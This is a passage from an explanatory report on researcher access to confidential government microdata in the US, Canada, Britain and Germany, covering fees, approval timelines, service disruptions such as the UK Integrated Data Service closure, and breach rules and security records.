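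Delays also cost the outsider more. If a journal asks for new results and the project needs a fourth year, the member pays about $2,200 more and the outsider $17,200 to $22,200 more. BEA does not charge for time spent waiting for clearance. It takes the first payment when it approves the project, but the year of access begins only after the researcher has met all the requirements.

The member's $11,900 does not include what her university pays to belong.

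### How universities share a room

Most universities don't have enough users to justify their own room, so many join a consortium that shares one. Members pay dues to the host, and their researchers usually pay no site fee. The Census Bureau calls joining a consortium the quickest and least costly way for an institution to get access.

In Boston, NBER has agreements with nine universities, including Harvard, MIT and Tufts, that cover lab fees for their faculty, students and staff. Other researchers generally pay from a grant. Boston University's agreement, described in *BU Establishes Membership with Boston Federal Statistical Research Data Center*, initially ran for two years and removed the per-project fee.

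Other centers combine several sources of money. The Census Bureau's *Michigan* page lists the University of Michigan's provost, its Institute for Social Research, Michigan State University and researchers' fees as funding sources. Faculty and graduate students at the two universities use the center free. In North Carolina, contributions from Duke, the University of North Carolina (UNC) and the research institute RTI pay for access to the Triangle Research Data Center. In 2023 the center waived fees for other universities in the UNC system to encourage use, though it warned that this might change. Researchers from elsewhere pay according to how often they use the room.

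A university can also buy access for a fixed number of projects. Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program* describes a one-time fee that covered four projects at Georgetown's center through 2024. Researchers still had to pay for data preparation and linkage, but could ask the university for up to $5,000 towards these and other expenses, such as travel and student wages.

Whether membership is worth the money depends on how many projects a university expects. Four outside projects at the customary rate would cost $60,000 to $80,000 a year, so dues below that would save money. A university with one occasional user would probably do better to pay the site fee. The University of Iowa (2025) asked its researchers about their interest before deciding whether to renew its membership in the Central Plains center, which had just opened a site at Iowa State University.

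Membership also makes it easier to start a risky project, because once the university has paid its dues, a professor doesn't need to find another $15,000. But if the Chicago economist moves to a non-member university halfway through her study, she may face a site fee for data she has been using for free.

### Canada, Medicare, Britain and Germany

Canada has a national version of the consortium. The Canadian Research Data Centre Network, or CRDCN, had 35 collaborating institutions in March 2026. Its core funders are Statistics Canada, three federal research funders and Quebec's research fund. Academics at the collaborating institutions pay nothing for research they direct themselves. Statistics Canada charges $3,500 a year for each project contract, plus tax, but the network or the university pays it. (All Canadian amounts are in Canadian dollars.)

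An academic outside the network pays $2,260 to set up a project and $6,117 for each year of access. Three years cost $20,611 (very roughly US$15,000), which is about a quarter to a third of the usual American site fee over the same period. She also has to work in a secure room, because the network offers remote access only to people at collaborating institutions.

The network charges more when the research is for a government, charity or company. A private-sector project from outside the network costs $28,897 over three years. If a contract includes people from different categories, the highest price applies. Adding one outside academic to a free contract could therefore cost the team $20,611, which is a good reason to leave the data work to colleagues inside the network.

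Using data from Medicare, the American health insurance program mainly for older people, costs much more. Under ResDAC's *Chronic Conditions Warehouse (CCW) Virtual Research Data Center (VRDC) Fees* (April 2026), a researcher who needs only the statistics package SAS pays $20,000 for her own access to the secure environment and $15,000 for the project in the first year. Renewing both costs $23,000 a year, so three years cost $81,000. Adding R and Python brings the three-year total to $96,000.

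Under the Medicare schedule, a second user adds $46,000 to the cheaper version over three years, whereas an FSRDC site fee normally covers the whole project. The Medicare schedule has no discount for member universities, but it allows quarterly renewals, so a researcher who needs three more months to answer a journal's referees can pay $5,750 instead of $23,000 for a full year.

The Medicare service's basic research fee includes up to three output reviews a week. Three more a week cost $5,000, and another terabyte of storage costs $1,500 a year. Projects in a separate category for "innovators" get more storage and reviews, but their project fee starts at $25,000 instead of $15,000.

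Public money pays for much of Britain's central service, the SRS. ADR UK has directly funded its development and expansion since 2018, according to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025), and ONS plans to keep running it indefinitely. In Germany, the Federal Employment Agency presumably pays for most of the FDZ's work. Published user charges are harder to find for these two services than for the North American ones.

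Even where access is free, universities have costs, such as meeting ONS's security standards for home access. Supervising a German terminal that is open 24 hours a week takes about 1,250 hours a year.

### Should users pay?

Fees are easiest to justify when a project creates extra work. Linking a list of names takes staff time but benefits only the project that requested it, and without a charge researchers would probably ask for more linkages than they need. Charging for extra output reviews also encourages teams to finish their analysis before they request results.

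Fees can also divide costs more fairly among users. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy (2026), which runs a repository of health data in Canada, used to recover some of its infrastructure costs through its charges for analysts' time. As more projects used the repository without an analyst, those that still needed one paid a larger share of the shared infrastructure costs. The centre gave this as one reason for its new fees.

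Charging per project can keep researchers out because most of a secure room's cost hardly changes with the number of users. If a room costs $180,000 a year and each project adds $3,000 in staff time, a host with ten projects must charge each one $21,000 to break even. A team that can afford only $15,000 stays away, although it would have covered its own $3,000 and contributed $12,000 to the room. If high fees drive away half the projects, the remaining five must pay $39,000 each, and some of them may leave too. Dues avoid much of this problem because they cover the fixed cost without charging for each new project.

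Full cost recovery is also hard to reconcile with the American benefit test. The economist's report on false closures will help the Bureau, yet she does the work unpaid, and her university may pay part of the salary of the Bureau employee who supervises her. The Bureau could reasonably reply that she gets data she could not obtain elsewhere, but that supports charging her and her university only part of the cost.

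Fees do not always save public money. Outside researchers often pay them from research grants, and the 1998 notice explicitly allowed centers to charge NSF-funded projects once NSF's start-up support had ended. In that case, federal money goes from NSF to a researcher's university, then to the host, and some of it probably ends up at the Census Bureau. NSF grants can therefore help pay for the administrator even if NSF does not do so directly, but with more paperwork.

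Public funding's main weakness is that governments can withdraw it. COSSA's *Issue 17 (September 8)* (2026), a newsletter from an association of social science organizations, reports that the President's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed dismantling NSF's social science directorate. In August 2026 NSF published 12 calls for foundational research, none of them from that directorate. The directorate's programs used to review the start-up grants for research data centers, so a university planning a new center would be unwise to count on getting a grant.

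Fees give only partial protection against staffing cuts, because a consortium's dues can pay an administrator's salary but can't quickly replace a specialist who knows how a survey works. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics have both lost many staff, and experts quoted in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) warned that the lost expertise would take time to replace.

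A sensible division would use public money or dues for the room and permanent staff, and charge projects for the extra work they cause. Canada comes close to this for academics at its member universities. In the United States, the project behind Castro's survey of prospective users was meant to lead to new funding models and a trial of financial support for institutions that struggle with the cost. Such support would help more researchers pay the fees, but would itself need funding.

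## How long access takes and what interrupts it

A researcher who needs only Census Bureau data should expect to wait six or seven months between submitting a proposal and opening the first file. The Bureau spends most of that time reviewing the project and then vetting the researcher. She waits again, usually for about six weeks, whenever she wants to take results out.

### A worked timeline

Suppose the Chicago economist and a colleague both submit proposals to the U.S. Census Bureau on 4 January 2027. The colleague wants to study commuting with the Bureau's household surveys, and the Bureau allows itself at most 12 weeks to decide. The economist's factory study uses tax data, so the IRS must also approve it, and the limit is 24 weeks. The Bureau tells applicants to plan for at least three to four months to get Special Sworn Status and six weeks to receive each set of cleared results. The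 table assumes that each analysis takes three months.

| Step | Colleague (household surveys only) | Economist (with tax data) |
|---|---|---|
| Submits proposal | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 |
| Gets a decision | 29 March | 21 June |
| Logs in for the first time | 29 June to 29 July | 21 September to 21 October |
| Finishes the analysis | 29 September to 29 October | 21 December to 21 January 2028 |
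| Receives cleared results | 10 November to 10 December | 1 February to 3 March 2028 |

The colleague has her first publishable numbers after ten or eleven months, and the economist after thirteen or fourteen. If the economist has a two-year grant that starts on the day she applies, more than a third of the grant period passes before she logs in. Both also spent time before January drafting their proposals with the administrator.

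These dates could move earlier if the review takes less than its maximum of twelve weeks. They could also slip, because vetting takes at least three to four months and the Bureau warns that unforeseen circumstances can extend it.

Most papers need more than one set of results. A paper that needs one release for the first draft and two more for a journal's referees would spend about 18 weeks in output review. Short, simple requests take less time, and requests that go to the Disclosure Review Board take longer.

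### What adds time

Some files, such as the Longitudinal Business Database, which follows firms over time, need approval from both the Census Bureau and the IRS. The limit for these reviews is 24 weeks, according to *How long does it take to review an application?* by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the common application portal. The same limit applies when a researcher combines files from two agencies, such as the Census Bureau's import records and the Bureau of Economic Analysis's survey of American investment abroad.

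No limit applies if a body outside the portal has to approve, such as a state government that supplied welfare records. The economist should check who must authorise each file before she chooses it, because a single state file could replace a 24-week limit with an open-ended wait.

Vetting takes longer for foreign nationals because they need additional processing, though the Bureau doesn't say how much longer. A team with one foreign member can start work without her while she waits.

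Linking outside data also takes time. After the Bureau receives a file, staff typically need about six weeks to process, catalogue and store it before the project can use it. If the economist's list of retrained workers arrives while investigators are still vetting her, those six weeks won't delay her. If the state doesn't sign the agreement until October, she will still be waiting for the list after she has started work.

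### How long reviews take in practice

The portal's managers publish average review times, which are shorter than the official limits. The table's figures are in calendar days and come from NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

| Who must approve | Limit | Average, December 2022 to December 2025 | Average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 84 | 75 | 53 |
| Several agencies on the portal | 168 | 115 | 129 |
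| A body outside the portal | None | 196 | – |

At the 2025 average, the commuting researcher would hear back on 26 February instead of 29 March and could log in by late May or June. The economist would hear back in mid-May.

The averages cover all the agencies on the portal, which had received 1,191 applications by the end of 2025, 317 of them that year. The Census Bureau's own reviews may be faster or slower. NCSES reports means rather than medians, so a few very slow cases could make the usual wait look longer than it is. If nine out of ten reviews took 40 days and the other took 300, the mean would be 66 days and the median 40.

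The averages also look better than researchers' experience because NCSES leaves out withdrawn applications, including those the portal withdraws automatically after six months of inactivity. A researcher who gave up after a request for major changes isn't counted, even if she had already waited for months.

In the portal's first year, approvals took 55 days on average and rejections took 111, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2023* (2024). The average for rejections was high in large part because one agency had trouble moving to the new system.

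All these numbers cover only the time up to the approval decision. The Bureau's figures for vetting and output review are planning advice, so there is less evidence about the months after approval than about the weeks before it.

In Britain, ONS counted 868 active SRS projects in July 2026, of which 254 had started in the previous twelve months. If the number of active projects is roughly stable, the average project stays open for about 3.4 years (868 ÷ 254). These counts don't show how long researchers waited to begin, because they would be the same whether the queue was three months or nine. However, *Integrated Data Service (ONS)*, a government assessment of a newer ONS platform, mentions a survey in which users of the old accreditation system complained of slow progress and too few updates.

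The German FDZ relies on a contract instead of a background investigation, so access should be faster than at the Census Bureau when the researcher's institution signs promptly. This is a guess based on the procedures, not on measured waiting times.

### Causes of delay, and attempts to fix them

The Bureau could save applicants the most time by vetting them while it reviews their projects. The commuting researcher could log in after three or four months instead of six or seven. But the Bureau would waste effort vetting people whose projects were later rejected. If reviewers turned down one project in five, investigators would have to vet 25% more people than they do now. The time saved might justify the extra work, although investigators' time is scarce too.

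Researchers who use data from several agencies may have to repeat training and clearances. In its report for 2023, NCSES noted that agencies did not accept each other's training or clearances, and it made 14 recommendations for reducing the duplication. The most ambitious was a "researcher passport" that several agencies would recognise. NCSES rated this as hard to achieve, partly because parent departments often control clearances and the agencies can't change the rules themselves. Two years later, NCSES still listed work on shared security training as a goal for 2026 and beyond.

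Some delays occur because the applicant has to revise the proposal, and two rounds of revision can easily add a couple of months. Researchers can shorten this delay by spending longer on the draft, and the Census Bureau says that help from an administrator greatly reduces the need for revisions.

Staff time also limits how many approved projects an agency can support. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts new projects on hold when it runs short of space or staff, and it has had a waiting list for some datasets, which a faster application form would not shorten.

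The common portal spared researchers from learning a separate process for each agency, but it is hard to tell whether it also made decisions faster, because the published averages begin with the portal. There has been little obvious change since then. Approvals averaged 55 days in the first year, and single-agency reviews averaged 53 days in 2025, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

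In 2026 the portal moved to a new site built by Mathematica, a research company that had won the contract from the University of Michigan. According to the SAP newsletter's *A New SAP Portal is Coming!* (2026), the old site would freeze on 26 May and the new one would open on 15 June. During those three weeks, researchers could read and download applications but not edit them, and agencies could not record decisions. The move seems to have gone roughly to schedule, because by 16 June BLS was sending applicants to the new address. The new site is meant to have simpler forms and better help, but these will do little to shorten the months of vetting, which agencies have handled outside the portal.

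Britain had a similar gap a year earlier. The outside supplier of its accreditation system stopped providing it in April 2025, and ONS briefly closed the system to move the records. ADR UK's *Government's underused tool* had warned users about this.

### The British platform that was meant to replace the SRS

ONS planned to close the SRS and move every project to a new platform, the Integrated Data Service (IDS). ONS's *Important update about the transition from the Secure Research Service* said researchers would get a cloud platform with far more computing power, on which they could eventually link any dataset to any other. Analysts across government would use it too.

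ONS repeatedly delayed the transition from the Secure Research Service (SRS) to the Integrated Data Service (IDS). In July 2023, after user testing, it lengthened the transition. According to ADR UK's *ONS Secure Research Service announces dates for the transition* (2024), ONS set firm dates in March 2024. The SRS would take no new applications after 30 September 2024 and would wind down until March 2026. In June 2024 the programme's board reviewed whether the IDS could meet SRS users' needs, and then dropped both dates. According to ADR UK's *ONS updates transition timelines from the ONS Secure Research Service* (2024), ONS still aimed for a full move, and staff would meanwhile send new projects to the IDS if it had the right data and tools.

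A year later ONS reversed the plan. ADR UK reported on 15 July 2025 that ONS would keep the SRS indefinitely and that the IDS was taking no new applications for external research. The IDS website had closed by 3 October.

By then the IDS had cost a great deal and had few users. ONS's *FOI reference*, a reply to a freedom of information request, puts spending on it at about £223.7 million over the five years to March 2025. In July 2025 the IDS had 29 live projects and had hosted 205 analysts, only 20 of them from outside government. About 120 staff worked on the IDS and its programme, while 66 ran the SRS, which had around 800 live projects.

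The spending comes to more than £1 million per user, but this figure is unfairly high because some of the money paid for general technology and data costs at ONS, and the platform was still new. The National Statistician, Sir Ian Diamond, told a member of the House of Lords in April 2025 that the service would cost about £4,645 per user per year once it was fully running. His letter appears in Parallel Parliament's *Office for National Statistics* (2025). For comparison, Government Transformation reported that the SRS cost £7 million to run in 2023, when it housed 842 projects, or about £8,300 per project.

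The main obstacle was getting data owners to agree to analysis on the IDS. The government's project inspectors had given the programme a red rating, their worst, and Diamond attributed it mainly to this difficulty. ONS could build the platform, but much of the data belonged to other departments. The problem remained even though the IDS had been accredited as secure under the Digital Economy Act since September 2023.

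Missing permissions seriously disrupt a linking platform, because a project can't move until all of its datasets have moved. If owners had given permission for 80% of datasets, and the permissions were independent, a project using five datasets would have only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of having all five available.

*Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* (Devereux, 2025) examined the performance and culture of ONS after problems with its core economic statistics. Its chapter on large programmes, the UK Statistics Authority's *Programme Delivery*, credits the IDS with some ground-breaking linkages, such as records that show how various kinds of surgery affect patients' return to work. But Devereux found the benefits very low relative to the cost, and take-up by government analysts outside ONS was also low. Several people told him that the programme had at first been "high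 handed", demanding data from departments and playing down their worries about security.

These weaknesses explain why the IDS wasn't ready in 2024. In 2025, ONS decided to stop taking outside projects, partly because it needed its staff elsewhere. Its Labour Force Survey had lost so many respondents that users doubted the results, and repairing the core statistics became the priority. In an August 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, Emma Rourke of ONS said that ONS would now use the linked data for those statistics and accept outside projects only by strict exception. ONS had already declined several applications, including seven that could have supported government goals on employment, health, crime and the economy. By February 2026, ONS had closed the programme and was putting its resources into improving its statistics. Low take-up probably made the IDS easy to cut.

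For most academics the episode caused more uncertainty than lost access. A team that began a three-year SRS project in April 2024 would have expected to move platforms halfway through. By July it no longer knew when it would move, and a year later it learned that it wouldn't have to. Researchers who had designed projects around linkages that only the IDS offered lost the most. ONS said it was working with ADR UK so that academics might get some of this data through the SRS.

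ONS avoided a worse outcome by keeping the old service (the SRS) open while it tested the new one (the IDS). If it had stuck to its March 2024 dates, the SRS would have stopped taking applications ten months before the IDS did.

### American pauses and cancelled projects

In the United States, some researchers lost access to data they were already using. Citing limited resources, BLS's *Notice of Suspension of some Restricted Data Access* (2025), dated 9 June, ended new applications and suspended current research for all restricted datasets except the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, which follow groups of young people into later life.

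BLS then cancelled the affected projects, both pending and under way, according to NCSES. The only exception was ongoing work with a file on fatal workplace injuries, which could continue until June 2026. About 80% of applications for the agency's restricted data are for the youth surveys, so most applicants were unaffected. But a researcher two years into a study of one of the other files could lose the whole project, even if she had followed the rules.

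Three other agencies paused applications in 2025. The table lists what they did alongside staffing figures from *2026 Midyear Update*, a report by Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) for the American Statistical Association.

| Agency | Change in staff, 2024 to 2026 | Researchers' access in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | −20% | Closed all but six datasets in the summer and cancelled most affected projects |
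| National Center for Education Statistics | −88% | Stopped reviewing applications in March, but still checked results from existing projects |
| IRS Statistics of Income Division | No public figure | Postponed its June application window and left projects approved in 2024 on hold |
| Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality | Not covered | Stopped reviewing applications for its drug-use survey in June, and planned to resume in January 2026 |
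| Census Bureau | −19% | No pause on the portal |

An unrelated rule can block access, as happened at the IRS. Outside researchers join its program through a personnel agreement, and the division could not sign these agreements during a freeze on human resources work. Researchers approved in 2024 could not start, and the division did not want to add a new group while they were waiting.

The Census Bureau lost almost as large a share of its staff as BLS but did not pause. Total headcount is a poor guide to research access, since many Census employees are part-time interviewers who have nothing to do with it. FSRDC funding may also have helped, because host institutions reimburse the Bureau for administrators and output review. Pierson and colleagues report that seven agencies were hiring again in 2026. The Bureau had 82 more employees in July than in June, but had lost more than 2,500 since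 2024.

Staff losses might also have slowed some reviews. Multi-agency reviews took about two weeks longer on average in 2025 than over the whole period since the portal opened, although single-agency reviews were quicker. Average review times don't capture the clearest damage, which was at the agencies that stopped reviewing altogether.

The 2025 government shutdown lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, and Minnesota Compass reports that BLS closed completely. On the first morning, the Census Bureau's main public data site was broken, and a banner said that staff would not answer inquiries until Congress provided funding (Axios' *The shutdown is cutting off data you paid for* (2025)). During the shutdown, the Bureau's parent, the Department of Commerce, also laid off about 300 employees, though a court ruling on 17 October temporarily lifted the dismissals (The Census Project's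 *October 2025 Census Project Update* (2025)).

It is unclear how much work researchers could do in the FSRDCs during those weeks. The host institutions stayed open, but the servers belong to the Bureau, and its staff clear the results. If output review stopped, a researcher who requested a table on 29 September and expected it on 10 November would have waited until at least 23 December, plus the time staff needed to clear the backlog. The delay would be awkward for a researcher with a journal deadline and serious for a doctoral student applying for jobs that autumn, who might not yet be allowed to mention her paper's main result.

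## Breaches, sanctions and the security record

Suppose an economist tells a colleague that laid-off workers lose about a fifth of their earnings, a week before the Census Bureau clears that figure for release. She has broken the rule against sharing results before clearance, but nobody has learned anything about a particular worker or plant. A count of "breaches" can include both her remark and the sale of a stolen file, so it is a poor measure of safety unless it separates such cases.

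| Failure | Example | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | She mentions a result before the Bureau clears it | She or a colleague reports it |
| Real disclosure | She emails a table in which one cell describes a single plant | The recipient or a later reader notices |
| Deliberate theft | She photographs records and sells them | Camera footage, server logs or the sale itself |
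| Government misuse | Officials use the records to find people to deport or prosecute | A lawsuit, a whistleblower or a journalist |

The Bureau has a detailed procedure for breaches by FSRDC researchers. It covers slips, disclosures and thefts, but not misuse by the government.

### After a suspected breach

The Census Bureau defines a breach as unauthorised access to, inspection of, or release of information that the law requires it to keep confidential. A researcher who looks up her neighbour in the data therefore commits a breach even if she tells nobody.

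The deadline for reporting a suspected breach depends on the data. Anyone who suspects a breach of personal information must tell the Bureau's computer incident team within an hour. For other confidential data, such as a company's sales, the researcher has one business day to tell a senior manager of the program. The deadline runs from when she first suspects a breach, so she can't spend a weekend looking for a missing printout before reporting it.

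Personal information here includes a person's education, medical history and employment history, as well as names and Social Security numbers. Researchers must report any release of information that someone might construe as personal. An economist who left a page of workers' job histories on a train would have an hour to report it.

Investigators then try to determine what data the incident involved, whether it was deliberate, and whether the researcher reported it herself. If the data are not personal, they also ask whether the Bureau would have approved the release had she requested it. They keep her identity confidential until they have verified a breach, and she can put a statement on file. If she denies an unapproved disclosure of non-personal data, the official in charge must consult the executive director of at least one center that had no part in the incident. The director is from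 outside the Bureau and is typically a professor, but the Bureau still makes the decision.

### Penalties for researchers and centers

If the Bureau would have approved the release anyway, the penalty depends on how many times the researcher has done this before. For census and tax data, the steps are:

| Offence | Effect on access | Who gets the letter or a copy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Suspension, for a period that the program's director sets | The researcher, her center's executive director, and her department chair or dean |
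| Second | A one-year ban on applying for new projects, starting when the current one expires | The researcher, the executive director and the head of her university |
| Third | Immediate suspension of Special Sworn Status and a lifetime ban | The researcher, the executive director and the head of her university |

The Bureau can soften its letters if the breach was accidental, especially if the researcher reported it. It can leave the researcher's dean out of the first letter and send the second letter to the dean instead of the university president.

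The second penalty is milder than it looks. A researcher with three years left on her project could apparently finish it, then would have to wait a year before applying for another. If she never planned another project, the penalty would harm only her reputation. The penalty for a first offence, by contrast, interrupts her current work.

If a disclosure breaks confidentiality law, the Bureau skips these steps and suspends the researcher's Special Sworn Status at once, even for a first offence. It also tells the IRS if tax data are involved. The deputy director then decides on further action, which may include a lifetime ban and referral to the Department of Justice for prosecution. If another agency supplied the data, that agency helps decide the penalty.

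The handbook gives the maximum criminal penalty as a fine of $250,000, five years in prison, or both. Title 13 still sets the maximum fine at $5,000, but according to the Congressional Research Service, a general provision on fines in Title 18, the federal criminal code, may override that amount. Tax law has almost the same criminal penalties for disclosure and also provides for civil damages.

The penalty section of Title 13 applies to people who publish or communicate protected information. A researcher who reads a neighbour's census answers and tells no one has committed a breach under the Bureau's definition, but the section doesn't obviously apply to her. The rule for federal tax information is stricter, because merely looking at it without a work-related need is illegal. The handbook gives the examples of looking at the tax records of a neighbour or a favourite television personality.

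A center must also review its procedures after any confirmed breach, and if it has two or more within 12 months, the Bureau may close it temporarily or permanently. The rule doesn't exclude harmless slips. If a center has 60 researchers, each with a 1% chance a year of a confirmed slip, the chance of at least two in a year is about 12%. Among 37 centers of that size, four or five would qualify for closure each year. The Bureau presumably doesn't intend that, and the word "may" lets it reserve closure for serious cases. Still, the risk of closure gives researchers a reason to prevent breaches by their colleagues, but also a reason not to report them.

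### How Britain pursues a breach

British services have also made employers share responsibility. One example is the breaches policy of the Administrative Data Research Network, ADRN (2015), which gave researchers access to linked government records. A legal representative of the researcher's employer was a party to the access agreement, so that both employer and researcher understood the penalties. The network treated a breach of procedure as a serious incident even if no data escaped. Organisations that supplied data could add their own conditions, and breaking those also brought penalties.

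ONS tells SRS applicants that if it suspects a breach, it may share their personal details with anyone involved in the investigation or sanction, including other accredited data services. A researcher whom ONS suspends might therefore struggle to keep working with similar data at another service. In Germany, the FDZ relies on the sanctions in its contract with the researcher's institution.

### Known incidents

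Neither the Census Bureau nor ONS appears to publish a regular count of breaches by researchers. Outsiders learn about them mostly from officials' remarks, notices to users and inspections.

The best-documented American case is the dispute over tax data that followed a 1999 IRS inspection. The dispute concerned missing approvals, and the IRS was partly at fault, so it is a poor example of researcher misconduct.

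The unexplained results that Neil Russell of the National Center for Health Statistics had seen in journal articles are more worrying. Some may have been harmless figures that nobody submitted for review, and others may have exposed someone.

In Britain, the Secure Research Service (SRS) users who connected from home without going through their organisation's network broke the rules, but doing so doesn't by itself disclose any data.

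The closest case of apparent theft comes from outside the statistical agencies. According to Becaris Publishing's *UK Biobank data breach raises renewed questions*, someone advertised data from UK Biobank, the country's largest biomedical research database, on an Alibaba-owned Chinese consumer website. UK Biobank had made the de-identified data available to researchers at three academic institutions. The listings came down after UK Biobank and the authorities contacted the platform, and there was no evidence that anyone had bought the data. UK Biobank suspended the institutions and the individuals responsible, and the British government began an investigation.

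The case shows that approval and a contract do not always stop people with access from passing data on. It is weaker evidence about secure rooms, because the seller presumably had a copy of the files, and the main purpose of an FSRDC or the SRS is to make sure that no researcher has one. The case was also discovered because the seller advertised the files, which most data thieves wouldn't do. If a researcher had quietly given the same files to a friend's company, UK Biobank might never have found out.

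Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada run comparable services. An absence of news reports is not enough to call their security record clean, which would require each operator's count of incidents and some idea of how thoroughly it looks for them.

### What auditors have examined

Government auditors have documented many weaknesses in how agencies protect confidential data, but mostly in the agencies' own systems and among their own staff.

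The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *2020 Census* (2017) examined how the Census Bureau obtained, used, kept and disposed of records from other governments and private suppliers while planning the census, and concluded that the Bureau needed better controls. The same office (2019) found that the Bureau had not fully implemented basic security practices for Title 13 data stored in the cloud, and that missing security settings had left critical systems vulnerable. The Bureau accepted all eight recommendations.

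In January 2020 an attacker got into some of the Census Bureau's servers. HSToday reports that the intruder tried and failed to create a backdoor for later use. In 2022 the inspector general had a team simulate an attack on the Bureau. According to The Record's *Census Bureau disputes inspector general claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*, the Bureau and the inspector general disagreed about how far the team got, although the inspector general wrote that the Bureau had concurred with every finding. The Bureau's remaining work included finishing the removal of old code from its systems.

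None of these audits tested what outside researchers do at an FSRDC. They matter to the comparison because an intruder on the Bureau's servers could have access to more than the one project's files that a researcher can use.

In-house researchers have had problems too. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed the IRS's Office of Research and found that over half of the projects it examined lacked proper approvals. It also found possible improper access to workstations at one site, which could have led to theft or disclosure, and its investigators took up the matter. Barring outside researchers would not have prevented any of this, because those who obtained tax data without approval were employees.

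The IRS inspects the agencies that receive its data. *Taxpayer Confidentiality* (1999), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, describes what the inspections found. At the time, 37 federal and 215 state and local agencies received or held tax information. At one agency, unauthorized contractors had access to tax information, and files containing it sat in open boxes. Others used unsecured dial-in modems or were slow to cut off employees who no longer needed access. GAO did not name the agencies or verify the findings, which are more than 25 years old and so are weak evidence about security now. But they show the kind of problem that inspectors find and that an agency might never report about itself.

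### Are serious breaches really rare?

A common defence of secure research environments is that they have had almost no serious breaches. This is plausible for the theft of whole datasets, but there isn't enough evidence to judge whether it is true of smaller disclosures.

There are good arguments in defence of the services' security record. Researchers can't download the files, and the server logs what they do. The first FSRDC outside Census headquarters opened in 1994, and the SRS had been running for 21 years when South and Corti were writing. If researchers had regularly stolen large files, some would probably have turned up for sale or in a court case by now.

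Most researchers also have little to gain from stealing data. An economist who has spent months getting approval would lose this line of research if she were banned for life, and a stranger's wage is of little use to her. Someone who is leaving academia to join a competitor of a firm in the data, or who wants to know an ex-husband's income, has more to gain. Such people are probably rare, but the security record depends more on them than on the average user.

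Citing the security record in defence of these environments assumes that breaches come to light. Anyone can check a published table later for disclosures, but a researcher who memorises a record or mentions one over lunch leaves no evidence to check. An agency could therefore have many undetected breaches and still report none.

Suppose ONS had never found a serious breach at the SRS, and the number of researchers had grown steadily from ten in 2004 to 1,900 in 2025. Together they would have used the service for about 20,000 researcher-years. When something has happened zero times in *n* trials, a standard rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, because at any higher rate there would be at least a 95% chance of having seen it. The breach rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 20,000 researcher-years, or about one serious breach every three and a half years with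 1,900 researchers.

This would be a very good record, but the calculation assumes that ONS finds every breach. If it finds one in ten, the same record of zero is compatible with a rate ten times as high, or nearly three serious breaches a year. Without an estimate of the share that agencies find, an observer can't choose between these two rates. The figure of zero recorded serious breaches is also an assumption.

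Incident rates can also mislead, depending on which researchers are counted. In *The future of the Secure Research Service*, a message to users from around 2023, ONS counted about 6,000 accredited researchers, of whom about 1,500 were working on projects at any given time. If there were five incidents a year, the rate would be one per 1,200 accredited researchers or one per 300 active researchers. The rate for active researchers is more useful because people who never log in have little opportunity to leak data.

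### Why people might not report

Agencies depend on researchers to report breaches that cameras and logs would miss, but researchers have a rather weak reason to do so under the American rules. If the economist reports her remark at lunch, the Bureau will suspend her for some period, perhaps two weeks. If she says nothing, there might be a 2% chance that somebody else reports her. On those invented numbers, staying silent means a shorter suspension on average unless the suspension for getting caught would be longer than 700 days (14 ÷ 0.02). The Bureau may spare her the letter to her dean if she comes forward, which helps, but its written policy doesn't commit it to waiving the suspension.

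Many researchers would report their own slips anyway, because they take the oath seriously or because hiding a small problem could turn it into a large one. They are less likely to report slips that seem trivial to them, which are probably the most common kind.

The Census Bureau warns in its handbook that publishing confidential records, even by accident, would probably make people less willing to answer its surveys. This gives the agency a strong reason to prevent breaches, but also a reason not to publicize any that occur.

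Researchers would probably report more slips if agencies promised not to suspend anyone who promptly reports a first harmless one. The recorded count would then rise, perhaps from five a year to twenty, and a newspaper might describe this as a collapse in security. Agencies could reduce that risk by publishing separate counts of slips, disclosures and thefts, along with the number of active researchers.

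They could also look for breaches instead of waiting for reports. FSRDC papers carry an approval number, so Bureau staff could take a random sample of 200 published papers and compare every figure with the files they released. If three papers contained uncleared numbers, the rate would be 1.5%, and staff could then check whether any of those numbers exposed a person or firm. Russell's experience suggests that such a search would find something. It would miss thefts and disclosures in conversation, but it would cost little and would measure the rate of at least one kind of breach, which is now a guess.

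### Is the government a bigger risk than the researchers?

An approved researcher sees one project's files, usually without names, and has little power over the people in them. The government also holds the names, and it can prosecute people, deport them or stop their benefits. Some of the events of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that the government poses the larger danger.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the law allows census answers to be used only for statistics, and nobody can use a person's census report as evidence in court without that person's consent. The Census Bureau may not give identifiable answers to other agencies, including the police. But political appointees supervise the people who apply these rules and can propose new ones.

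In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration team charged with cutting spending, began collecting data from across the government. The Washington Post reported on 6 February that DOGE representatives were feeding sensitive Education Department data into AI software, according to Unbreaking's timeline *Data Security*. Several lawsuits alleged that officials had violated privacy protections, according to OPB's *DOGE's data efforts threaten future U.S. data, experts warn* (2025). In the same article, Bates, an expert who retired from the Census Bureau in 2020, called DOGE's access to data "unauthorized and illegal".

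Tax records are a clearer example. Public Citizen's *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE* reports that a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against mass disclosure of taxpayers' information to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that welcomed the ruling, and a preliminary injunction is not a final judgment. Still, it took a court order to stop a transfer larger than any FSRDC researcher could make.

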